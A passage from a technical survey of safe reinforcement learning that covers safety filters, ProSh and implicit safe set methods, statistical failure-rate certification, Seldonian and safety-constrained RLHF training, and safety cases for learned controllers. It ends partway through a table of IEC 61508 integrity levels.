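The theorem also assumes that the filter acts continuously, whereas a real controller acts at intervals. With α = 10 per second, the filter lets the robot keep moving at 2 m/s when it is 1.2 m from the wall. If the next check comes 0.2 seconds later, the robot is 0.8 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in a small simulation with a time step of 0.01 seconds. Controls that were safe in continuous time let the study's measure of danger jump well above its limit, while controls computed for the actual time step brought it down steadily.

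A barrier filter can also keep a robot from completing its task. Suppose the goal lies directly behind an obstacle and the policy always proposes to drive straight toward the goal. The filter slows the robot to a halt in front of the obstacle. Since neither the state nor the proposal changes after that, the robot stays there, safe but never reaching the goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) cites several analyses of such undesired resting points.

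### Reachability values and Lyapunov functions

The braking formula was easy to find because the example has only two variables. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing the largest possible safe set. Let ℓ(s) be the amount by which state s violates the constraint, so it is zero in a safe state. The reachability value V(s) is the worst violation that will occur from s onwards if the robot acts as well as possible and disturbances are as harmful as possible. The robot can stay safe exactly when V(s) = 0. Without disturbances, and in discrete time, the value satisfies

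V(s) = max( ℓ(s), minₐ V(s′) ),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. A filter can then allow every action that leads to a state with V = 0.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used the classical computation, which divides the state space into a grid, on systems with at most six dimensions. With 20 levels per dimension, the grid for an 18-dimensional system would have about 2.6 × 10²³ cells.

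Neural networks can represent V without a grid. The equation for V resembles the one used to train ordinary critics, with a maximum in place of a sum, so a program can fit V to rollouts without a model. Ganai and colleagues list model-free applications with up to 112 state dimensions, most of them laser distance readings. However, five of the seven model-free methods in their overview don't account for disturbances. Most of the model-based methods handle worst-case disturbances, but none of them goes beyond ten dimensions.

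A learned value is also only an estimate, and its errors are dangerous near the boundary of the safe set. If the robot needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s but the network estimates 0.9 m, the filter intervenes too late and the robot hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Ganai and colleagues list provable convergence to a solution valid for the policy being learned as one advantage of reachability values. They still call for verification of the learned solution, since convergence in the limit does not show that a particular network has converged.

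A *Lyapunov function* works like a budget that can only be spent. For an expected-cost constraint, it is a function L that is never negative, starts at or below the limit d, and satisfies

c(s, a) + E[ L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

for every action the filter allows. If L is 10 in the current state, an action that costs 1 and leads to an average L of 8 is acceptable. Adding up the inequality over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most L in the starting state, and so at most d. The filter thus enforces a limit on the average, and the jamming policy, which gets stuck in one episode in ten, could pass it.

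Designers usually build L from the expected cost of a known safe policy, and they have to estimate that cost. If the inequality is off by 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the expected cost can exceed the limit by 10. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) note in *PROSH* that such methods depend on accurate safety critics, on linear approximations around the current policy and on a well-behaved backup policy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the linearised version cannot guarantee zero violations.

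### ProSh and the learned cost critic

ProSh (Hamel-De le Court et al.) also enforces an expected-cost constraint but needs neither a model nor a known safe policy. It learns a *backup critic*, Q_b(s, a), which estimates the lowest discounted cost the robot can achieve after taking action a in state s. The action with the lowest estimate is the backup action.

The policy's input includes a risk budget, which starts at the cost limit. The policy proposes probabilities for several actions and assigns each action a share of the budget. The shield raises any share that is below the critic's estimate for that action. If the average share then exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the backup action until the average is within the budget.

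In the earlier example, route A costs 40, route B costs 10, and the limit is 25. If the policy always proposes A, the shield adds B with probability λ, where

(1 − λ)·40 + λ·10 = 25,

so λ is one half. This is the best feasible mixture, which a conventional shield would miss because it would block route A altogether. If the environment is random, the budget rises after bad luck by as much as the critic's estimate has worsened. This keeps the average correct, but a single episode can go well over the limit.

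If the critic puts the cost of route A at 30 instead of 40, and the policy assigns A a share of 30, the shield mixes in only 25% of B and the expected cost is 32.5. Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions. For a starting budget x₀ that is at least the critic's own estimate of what the task requires, the theorem is

expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a largest error of 0.005 allows an excess of 1 and an error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20. At 0.5 the permitted excess is 100, which is the largest possible discounted cost if each step costs at most 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out. (Elsewhere in the paper the slack has slightly different forms, one of them about half as large, but it always grows in proportion to Δ/(1 − γ).)

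This bound holds for every policy behind the shield, including an untrained one, regardless of how the policy learns. But the critic also starts untrained. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues claim safety during training under "mild, practically achievable assumptions", and they cite results showing that the critic's error tends to zero for finite tables with enough exploration, for very wide networks that stay close to their initial weights, and for fitting on a growing data set. None of these results gives the error of a particular network at a particular point in training. In the first episodes, when safety is most in doubt, Δ may be so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

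The proof that the shield preserves the best attainable reward covers only deterministic environments. In tests on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each, ProSh mostly kept its average cost within limits of 5 or 10. On Point Goal, however, the paper reports that every method except one very cautious baseline was unsafe. These results suggest that the critic was often accurate enough, but they do not measure Δ.

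### The implicit safe set algorithm

Zhao and colleagues aim for a stricter guarantee, no collision at any step, without equations of motion. They consider robots that avoid circular obstacles on a flat floor. Their *safety index* φ has the opposite sign to a barrier function, so negative values are safe. In its simplest form, for a robot that heads straight for an obstacle at speed v, it is

φ = σ + d_min − d + k·v,

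where d is the distance between the two centres, d_min is the smallest permitted distance, σ is an extra margin, and k sets how much room the robot needs per unit of speed. The general version uses the speed at which the gap is closing, so a robot that drives past an obstacle needs less room.

The filter has to find the action nearest to the policy's proposal that keeps φ at or below zero at the next step or, if φ is already positive, reduces it by a set amount. It uses a simulator to predict the result of each candidate action. Starting from the rejected proposal, it searches in several random directions, doubling the step length until it finds a safe action, and then locates the boundary between safe and unsafe actions by repeated halving. If this fails, it searches a grid of actions, making the grid finer until it finds a safe one.

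This search can succeed only if a safe action exists. For continuous time and this form of the index, Zhao and colleagues prove that one always does if

k ≥ v_max/b,

where v_max is the top speed and b the strongest braking. The bound is the time the robot needs to stop from top speed. With v_max = 2 m/s and b = 2 m/s², k has to be at least 1 second, so the robot must keep at least 2 m of room at top speed although it can stop in 1 m. At half speed, it keeps 1 m and needs only 0.25 m. That is the price of a simple rule that needs no equations.

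A more elaborate theorem covers controllers that act at intervals. It states that a robot in the safe set never leaves it, and that a robot outside the set returns to it in finite time. The assumptions are considerable:

- The effects of actions are deterministic.
- The robot can produce any acceleration and turning rate within its limits.
- The interval between actions is short enough.
- At most one obstacle is critical at any time.

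Zhao and colleagues say these conditions are easy to meet in practice. That is plausible for a robot in an open hall, but a narrow gap between two pillars would violate the last condition.

The PPO policy learns without a model, but the filter that overrides its actions relies on a simulator. The whole method is called model-free because it doesn't use the equations inside the simulator. However, the simulator returns the next state for any state and action the filter chooses, which is everything a deterministic transition model contains. It is fairer to say that the filter uses a black-box model, and its safety guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

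In the tests, the black-box model predicted the effects of actions perfectly because the filter simulated each candidate action in the same physics simulator that served as the test environment, then reset the simulator to its previous state. The filtered PPO policy was tested with the Point robot on eight versions of the Goal and Push tasks, with one or four hazards or pillars and five training runs each. It had no violations at any point in training, even early on, when it had learned almost nothing. A test with the four-legged Doggo robot and one hazard also had no violations. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, with a cost limit of zero, had violations on all eight Point tasks.

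The filter reduced reward only slightly. Across the eight tasks, it averaged 95% of the reward of the other constrained methods, with a standard deviation of 9%. The reduction was larger on Push with four hazards, where its reward was 73% of plain PPO's, although PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had similarly low rewards there.

The same experiments included another filter, which learns a linear approximation of how actions affect the cost and uses it to correct them. With this filter, the cost per step over training ranged from 0.61 to 1.21 times that of PPO with no filter. Both filters sat between the policy and the robot, but Zhao and colleagues found this one's linear model too inaccurate for the simulated physics, and nothing ensured that a safe action existed. The difference between the two filters is good evidence that placing a filter there does little unless its information is accurate.

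On a physical robot, the simulator would have to reproduce the current state, including the obstacles, and then predict the effect of every candidate action before the next action is due. Without parallel computing, one search took about 0.08 seconds for the Point robot and 0.46 seconds for Doggo, and the simulation accounted for 98% of the time in a separate timing test. Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a faster learned model, and leave handling that model's errors to future work.

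### How to check what a filter relies on

Every guarantee above depends on a model, a simulator, a critic or a *certificate* (a function, such as a barrier or Lyapunov function, that proves safety if it satisfies its inequality everywhere). The guarantees are therefore best compared by how well a designer can check what each one depends on.

| Filter | Relies on | Possible check | What the check can miss |
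|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | abstract model | compare recorded movements with those the model allows | rare movements, misread sensors |
| Barrier function | equations, braking limit | prove the inequality, then measure braking on the worst floor | conditions outside the tests |
| Learned reachability value or Lyapunov function | the network's accuracy in every state | verify the inequality over the whole state space | errors in the model behind the inequality |
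| ProSh | backup critic | compare predicted and observed costs | errors in states the robot has not visited |
| Implicit safe set algorithm | simulator | replay recorded actions and compare the outcomes | situations absent from the recordings |

The absolute shield's model is the easiest to disprove. It lists what can happen, without probabilities, so a single recorded slide of two cells would show that the model in the corridor example is wrong. The designer could then add the longer slide and recompute the shield. A probabilistic shield's model is harder to check because distinguishing a probability of 5% from one of 8% takes many observations.

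A learned certificate has to satisfy its inequality in infinitely many states, and checking a large random sample does not prove that it does. If the designer knows how fast the two sides of the inequality can change, checking a grid of points is enough, as long as the inequality holds at each point with enough margin to cover the gaps between points. In the braking example, distances up to 5 m and speeds up to 2 m/s at a spacing of 0.01 give about 100,000 points. Six variables with 200 levels each give 6.4 × 10¹³ points, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, the same growth that made learning a certificate attractive.

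A barrier function that is a network of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, is linear on each of many regions. A program can in principle check these regions one by one and either prove that the barrier inequality holds or find a state that violates it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) cites 2023 work on exact verification of such functions. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the size of the network. A proof applies only to the equations of motion it uses, so the designer still has to test how the real system brakes.

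The critic in ProSh is the hardest to check. The bound includes the critic's largest error over all states and actions, but rollouts reveal errors only for the states the robot visits and the actions it takes. Rollouts also don't directly show the lowest achievable cost. If the backup policy incurs a cost of 12 where the critic predicted 8, either the critic's estimate is too low or a better backup policy exists. A cautious designer would treat the prediction as wrong either way, since the robot has no better backup available.

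### When a filter is worth using

The main argument for a filter is that it separates safety from performance. A designer can retrain or replace the policy, which may contain millions of parameters, without repeating the safety proof. The filter is much smaller and easier to scrutinize. An engineer can read the braking rule above and test its one physical constant. Run-time assurance in aviation and industry uses the same division. A shield can also speed up learning, because the robot spends no time on actions that end in a crash, although Könighofer and colleagues caution that restricting exploration sometimes slows learning.

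The barrier filter keeps the robot off the wall as long as its equations hold and it acts fast enough. No training method in the earlier sections gives a comparable step-by-step guarantee for a neural network policy. Under ordinary settings, CPO's bound is too loose to exclude any level of constraint violation. A filter is clearly the stronger choice for hazards with simple physics, such as braking distance, height or speed.

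The usual objection to safety filters is that they are too conservative, because each uncertainty adds to the safety margin. At 2 m/s, the robot needs 1 m to stop on a good floor. Allowing for half the grip raises this to 2 m, and a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds adds another 0.4 m. A robot that needs 2.4 m of clearance at that speed can work in a warehouse but would have to move very slowly through an ordinary office. Reducing the margin would let it move faster but would weaken the guarantee.

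Filters also become harder to build as more variables affect safety. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states, and point out that a shield can ignore anything that does not affect safety, such as the temperature or the destination. But whether a humanoid robot falls depends on dozens of joint angles and speeds, and the model must include them all. If the robot observes only part of the state, computing an exact shield becomes hard or even impossible, and the designer must use one that blocks some safe actions.

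Some states have no safe action. A person may step out from behind a door within the robot's stopping distance, or two vehicles may approach from opposite sides. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists for such cases unless the designer relaxes the requirement. If the robot ends up outside K, the proof no longer applies and the filter needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available. The implicit safe set algorithm is a partial exception because its theorem covers the return to safety. In tests that started from an unsafe state, it brought the robot back within 100 steps. But a collision may happen in the meantime, so the designer also has to show that such states are rare.

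## Certifying a finished policy by testing

Testing can give a trained policy a guarantee that its training method does not provide. The designer freezes the policy, runs it for independent episodes, counts the failures and computes an upper bound on the probability of failure. The calculation uses only the outcomes, so it works equally well for policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian or CPO and for a vendor's secret program. The designer also decides what counts as a failure, such as any contact with an obstacle or a total cost above 25.

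### Bounds on the failure probability

Let p be the unknown probability that an episode fails. All of n independent episodes are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a policy completes n independent test episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate per episode is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For fifty episodes, the exact bound is 5.8%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 episodes without a violation, or about eight hours if each lasts ten seconds. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes almost a year with episodes of the same length.

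If k episodes fail, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound is the failure rate p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5%. A single failure raises the number of episodes needed to certify a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the exact bound over the usual normal approximation, which can be too optimistic. With no failures, the normal approximation has zero width, so it would give an upper bound of zero even after a single episode.

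*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many episodes it takes to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

| Failures in the test | Episodes needed | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The confidence level limits the chance that a policy that misses the target will pass the test, but the share of approved policies that miss the target also depends on which policies are tested. Suppose a designer runs the 2,995-episode test on 1,000 policies, of which 900 fail just over once in 1,000 episodes and 100 fail about once in 10,000. About 45 of the worse policies and 74 of the better ones would pass, so 38% of the approved policies would miss the target.

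### Bounds on the expected cost

For an expected-cost constraint, the designer needs a bound on an average. If the cost of an episode always lies between a and b, and Ĉ is the average over n episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives

C(π) ≤ Ĉ + (b − a)·√( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − α. An episode of 1,000 steps can cost anything from 0 to 1,000. After 3,000 episodes and with α = 0.05, the last term is 22, so the measured average has to be below 3 to certify a limit of 25. Reducing the term to 5 takes 60,000 episodes.

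The range b − a causes most of the difficulty. On Point Goal, GS and colleagues measured an average reward of 21.7 over 10,000 episodes, but their lower bound was −278. That gap implies that they allowed for a reward range of 20,000. A controller that shuts the robot down after 100 steps of contact would cut the cost range to 100 and the allowance from 22 to about 2, but the shutdown rule would then have to stay in place during real use.

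Empirical Bernstein bounds use the measured spread of the costs as well as their range. For a policy like the jamming policy, whose episode costs have a standard deviation of 75, a standard version reduces the allowance from 22 to about 7. With few samples, the range still has the larger effect on the bound. *SGM* (2025), which applies such tests to programs that modify themselves, reports an average gain of 2.2 percentage points over 30 paired runs of an image classifier, with a lower bound of −66.

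### Selection, stopping and retraining

These bounds hold for a policy that the designer chose before seeing the test episodes. Suppose that training saved 100 checkpoints, each of which fails in 10% of episodes. The designer tests each one for 50 episodes and, if one never fails, selects it and claims a failure rate of at most 5.8%. A given checkpoint has a 0.5% chance of completing all 50 episodes without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 40%.

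The simplest correction divides the error allowance by the number of checkpoints. Each then gets 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and the bound after 50 clean episodes becomes

1 − 0.0005^(1/50) = 14%.

To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 in this way, each checkpoint needs about 7,600 episodes, or 760,000 in total. Choosing a checkpoint with the original 5,000 episodes and then running 2,995 new ones on that checkpoint alone takes far fewer episodes. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) fixes the policy first, then draws the test's starting states independently of training and model selection.

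Testing candidate policies until one passes creates the same problem. If each candidate fails once in 1,000 episodes on average, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 14 passes is 51%. The designer can plan for retries by giving the first test half of the 5% allowance, the next a quarter, and so on. The first test then needs about 3,690 clean episodes.

The number of episodes also has to be fixed in advance. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. Giving up early doesn't make an unsafe policy more likely to pass, but extending the test until the policy passes does. Suppose a designer works down the full version of their table, stopping after 45 episodes if none failed, after 77 if at most one failed, or after 105 if at most two failed. A policy with a true failure rate of 5% then has about an 18% chance of passing,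 although the stated error is 10%.

Retraining after the test invalidates the certificate, even if the change is small. If the new policy chooses a different action with probability at most η at each step, its failure probability can exceed the old one by up to

1 − (1 − η)^1000.

For η = 0.001, this is 63 percentage points. To keep the increase below 0.1 points, the policies can differ on at most about one step in a million. Freezing a policy therefore means freezing everything that affects its actions, including any safety filter, the random noise in its actions, and the running averages that many programs use to rescale sensor readings.

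### Test conditions and real use

The episodes also have to be independent. If a designer runs 3,000 episodes on 30 floor layouts, and the layout largely decides whether the robot gets stuck, the test contains little more information than 30 trials. Counting each layout as one trial gives an upper bound of 9.5% after a clean test, rather than the 0.1% from counting episodes. Drawing a new layout for every episode avoids this problem.

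Even a perfect test covers only the conditions it includes. If 5% of real episodes take place on wet floors and the test had none, a 0.1% bound on the dry-floor failure rate allows an overall failure rate of up to 5.1%.

GS and colleagues measured how quickly a certificate can stop being useful. They used four algorithms (PPO, TRPO and their Lagrangian versions) on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training one policy for each combination, then ran each policy for 10,000 episodes per setting. An episode failed if the robot did not complete its task or if the total cost exceeded 100. Under normal conditions, only two of the twelve policies had an upper bound on the failure rate of 5% or less. TRPO-Lagrangian on Car Goal failed in 4.6% of episodes but did not pass because its upper bound was 5.1%.

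TRPO-Lagrangian did pass on Point Goal, until the experimenters added random noise. The noise levels below are relative to the range of each signal.

| Noise | Goal missed | Cost above 100 | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 10% on actions | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% on sensors | 31% | 11% | 39% |
| 10% on sensors | 62% | 15% | 67% |
| 10% on both | 63% | 15% | 68% |

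Most of the additional failures were missed goals, but the share of episodes over the cost budget also rose sevenfold. The same policy kept its failure rate near 3% under disturbances of up to 6% described as adversarial. Random sensor noise of 5% caused far more failures, so either the two percentages use different scales or the attack was weak. The result is therefore little evidence of how the policy would perform against a capable attacker.

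The certificate also depends heavily on the budget of 100. Training used a limit of 25 on the average cost, and the policy's measured average was 29. Under the mild "adversarial" disturbances, the average upper bound on the failure rate was 3.3% with a budget of 100 per episode and 47.5% with a budget of 25. Each algorithm was trained only once, which is enough to certify those particular policies but not to rank the algorithms.

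Passing a test of one length does not guarantee safety over longer use. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the probability of having had no failure by step t eventually shrinks in proportion to γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 determined by the policy and its environment (not the discount factor). The starting state affects how high this probability is, but not its eventual rate of decline. A robot with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in each episode has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 episodes. If it runs without being reset, it may also reach states that never appeared in testing.

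### Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing

A direct test for very rare failures takes too long, so engineers try to make the failures more frequent. Importance sampling changes the test conditions and then corrects for the change. Suppose that one real episode in 10,000 takes place on a wet floor, and that the robot fails in 1% of those, which makes one failure per million episodes. The designer makes half of the test episodes wet and gives each a weight equal to its real probability divided by its test probability:

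0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.

In 10,000 test episodes, about 50 fail. The weights of the failed episodes add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million. An ordinary test of the same length would probably have produced no failures.

This is a good estimate of the failures on wet floors, but a poor upper bound on all failures. Even if the other 5,000 episodes, all on dry floors, were without failures, they would only show that the failure rate on dry floors is below about 0.06%, or 600 in a million. Importance sampling can certify a very low overall rate only if the designer has other grounds for ruling out failures in the conditions that the test makes less frequent. The weights also have to be right. If wet floors are ten times as common as the designer believes, failures on wet floors will be ten times as common as estimated.

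Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. A second program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as wheel slip and sensor noise. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so it learns to look for the most likely way for the policy to fail.

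One failure found by search proves that the policy is not perfectly safe, and its probability is a lower bound on the failure rate. If three slips in a row cause a collision and each has a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the failure rate is at least one in a million. A search that finds no failures provides no upper bound, however long it runs. Its episodes are not random draws from real use, so the 3/n rule does not apply.

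*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt in two ways. It applies Clopper-Pearson bounds to sampled answers, and it uses the model's internal features to guide a search through the tree of possible continuations for branches likely to be harmful. The search produced useful lower bounds even when harmful answers were extremely rare.

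### Seldonian algorithms

The test can also be part of the learning algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a class of algorithms that they named Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Thomas et al. (2019) later presented the framework in the journal *Science*. If a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns for data D, and g measures the excess of unwanted behaviour over what the user tolerates, the algorithm has to satisfy

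P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to find a promising candidate and the rest to compute an upper bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found", and the user keeps the existing policy or collects more data.

The formula counts "no solution found" as safe, so an algorithm that always returns that result satisfies it. A good Seldonian algorithm must also return useful policies reasonably often. The guarantee applies to one use of the held-out data. A user who gets "no solution found", changes the settings and tries again on the same data has the same problem as the designer who chose among 100 checkpoints.

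Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets the insulin dose before a meal. The constraint was that a new policy must not increase dangerously low blood sugar compared with the current treatment. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that broke this constraint, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. Zero failures in 200 trials puts the Seldonian algorithm's failure probability below 1.5% with 95% confidence, by the exact binomial formula.

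### Testing with another policy's data

The diabetes algorithm evaluated new treatments using only records from the old one. Such an *off-policy* test lets a designer reject a dangerous policy without ever running it. It applies importance sampling to the actions, with the same unbiased weighting that RSGF-RL uses for old rollouts:

w = Πₜ π′(aₜ|sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ),

where π is the old policy and π′ the new one. The old policy has to take every action that the new one might take at least occasionally.

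Because the weight is a product over steps, its variance grows quickly with the length of the episode. Suppose the old policy turns left or right with equal probability at every step, while the new one turns left 60% of the time. Each left turn multiplies the weight by 1.2, and each right turn multiplies it by 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight is 1.04ᵀ for an episode of T steps. This is roughly the number of episodes from the old policy that carry as much information as one episode from the new policy.

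| Steps per episode | Old episodes per new episode |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁷ |

For 100 steps, 5,000 recorded episodes are therefore equivalent to about 100 direct ones. Hoeffding's bound does even worse, because it depends on the largest possible weight, which is about 80 million. Each record in the diabetes study covered one day and only a few doses, so the weights stayed manageable. A learned critic can reduce the variance, but it brings back estimator bias, and the bound then holds only if that bias is limited.

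### Language models fine-tuned under harm constraints

Recent work applies the Seldonian test to language models. Developers commonly fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training increases the predicted reward. Safe RLHF (2023) adds a cost model trained on judgments of harm and uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost. In the standard formulation, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action, so the long horizons that cause problems for robot policies do not arise.

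Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, developed HC-RLHF, which trains against a tightened limit and then tests the finished model on held-out prompts. The model passes if

Ĉ + t·s/√m ≤ τ,

where Ĉ is the average cost of its answers, s their standard deviation, m the number of prompts and τ the limit. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution. With 4,000 prompts and an allowed error of 10%, the average has to be below the limit by about 2% of a standard deviation.

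The HC-RLHF experiments fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest, each with a training set of 1,000 prompts, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. If the trials count as independent, zero failures in 30 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the guaranteed maximum of 10%. But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject a model that exceeded the limit.

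Another experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 reserved for the test. In a single trial, HC-RLHF met all five limits tried, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. On 100 other prompts, a larger language model rated HC-RLHF's answer as less harmful in 46% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 29%.

The certificate covers only the average score from the cost model, so it doesn't directly limit harm. If 99% of answers score −1.5 and 1% score +50, the average is about −1 and meets a limit of 0. The zero point is also arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so it would fit the data equally well if a constant were added to every score. They omit the terms that Safe RLHF uses to push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of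 harmless answers below it.

A cost model also makes mistakes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that its cost model agrees with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. If the remaining 8% were all harmful answers that the model missed, a policy certified to give at most 1% harmful answers according to the model could give up to 9% according to people.

The t-test also assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which fails when harm is rare and severe. If a robot incurs a cost of 1,000 in one out of 1,000 episodes on average and zero in the rest, its expected cost per episode is 1. A test of 500 episodes has a 61% chance of including no costly episode, in which case the t-test gives an upper bound of zero. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which avoids this error but requires a known range for the cost. They also assume that users'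 prompts after release resemble those in the test, and acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) replaces the average with a chance constraint. It limits the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes the desired answer less likely by more than a set amount. The method corrects each update much as a barrier filter corrects an action. In the main experiments, the tolerated share was 5% of 5,000 examples, and half of the fine-tuning data was deliberately harmful. The guarantee covers only those 5,000 training examples and requires exact values for the constraint and its gradient. The paper notes that noise from small batches can cause violations. The models were also tested on 700 separate harmful prompts. If a model had no failures on that many prompts, the result would support an upper bound of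 0.4% on its failure rate for similar prompts, whatever the training method.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs by requiring that the new model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost level. Many harmless answers therefore can't offset a few very harmful ones, but if the reference model is unsafe, the new model may be too.

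### One tested policy or every iterate

Testing the final policy requires far weaker assumptions than proving a theorem about training. The test does not depend on the size of the network, the step size, the curvature of the cost or the bias of a critic, and it bounds the probability of failure directly. Testing for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes eight hours if no failures occur, whereas a single update in the earlier RSGF-RL example needed about 155 years of robot time.

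However, an on-policy test can approve a policy only after running it. A designer could test each of 1,000 iterates with about 9,900 episodes and obtain a valid bound for all of them, but an unsafe iterate would cause harm during its own test. Off-policy tests can screen each new policy before its first run if episodes are short. For longer episodes, the designer needs a safety filter or a theorem about the updates.

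If training takes place in simulation, as Wagner and colleagues assume for their method, testing the final policy is enough. That test is only as reliable as the simulator, so the designer should repeat it on the physical robot. If the test plan allows no collisions, the physical test causes at most one, because the designer can stop the test as soon as one occurs.

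## Deploying learned controllers in safety-critical systems

A test can bound how often a policy fails under the test conditions, but before that policy controls a vehicle or a machine near people, the developer usually has to show that the whole system is acceptably safe. The standard way to do this is with a *safety case*, a structured argument that links each hazard to a requirement and each requirement to evidence. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) say that safety cases are challenging to construct for components trained by reinforcement learning, and propose a framework that they try out on small drones.

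### A safety case for a delivery vehicle

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) work through most of a safety case for a simulated delivery vehicle in Safety-Gymnasium. The vehicle has to reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle before its energy runs out. Its safety limits come from a study of what could go wrong. A total of about 20 time steps in the unsafe zones can damage the goods, and a collision can endanger the people who have to recover the vehicle. The customary benchmark limit of 25 is not based on a study of this kind.

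The development team trained a policy with a fixed penalty on cost and ran 1,000 test missions. A separate verification team then used a test plan the developers had not seen, running 500 missions with random starting positions and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers' test | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
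| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy appeared to pass both general tests but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise revising the training and test plans.

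Even the general results do not show that the controller meets its requirements. It reached the goal in 60.8% of 500 missions, which gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 57%, so the test does not establish the required 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the results give only an average of 15.5 steps, and many missions could have exceeded 20. Training with an expected-cost constraint would not have solved this problem, because that constraint also limits only an average.

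The verification team also built a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle from 5,000 further runs. A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of specified events in such a model, gave a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal and a 5.8% chance of a collision. These figures are exact for the simplified model, but the model is based on sampled runs of the same simulator. The paper's printed formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the team checked the intended properties, but a model checker cannot detect that a requirement has been written incorrectly.

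A theorem about constrained training could supply one step of this argument, from the training procedure to the policy's expected cost. The developer would still have to justify the limit on that cost and show that the theorem's assumptions hold on the real vehicle.

### Failure-rate targets

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For a function in continuous use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates per hour. The last column below shows how long a single system would have to run without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below the upper end of the range.

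| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
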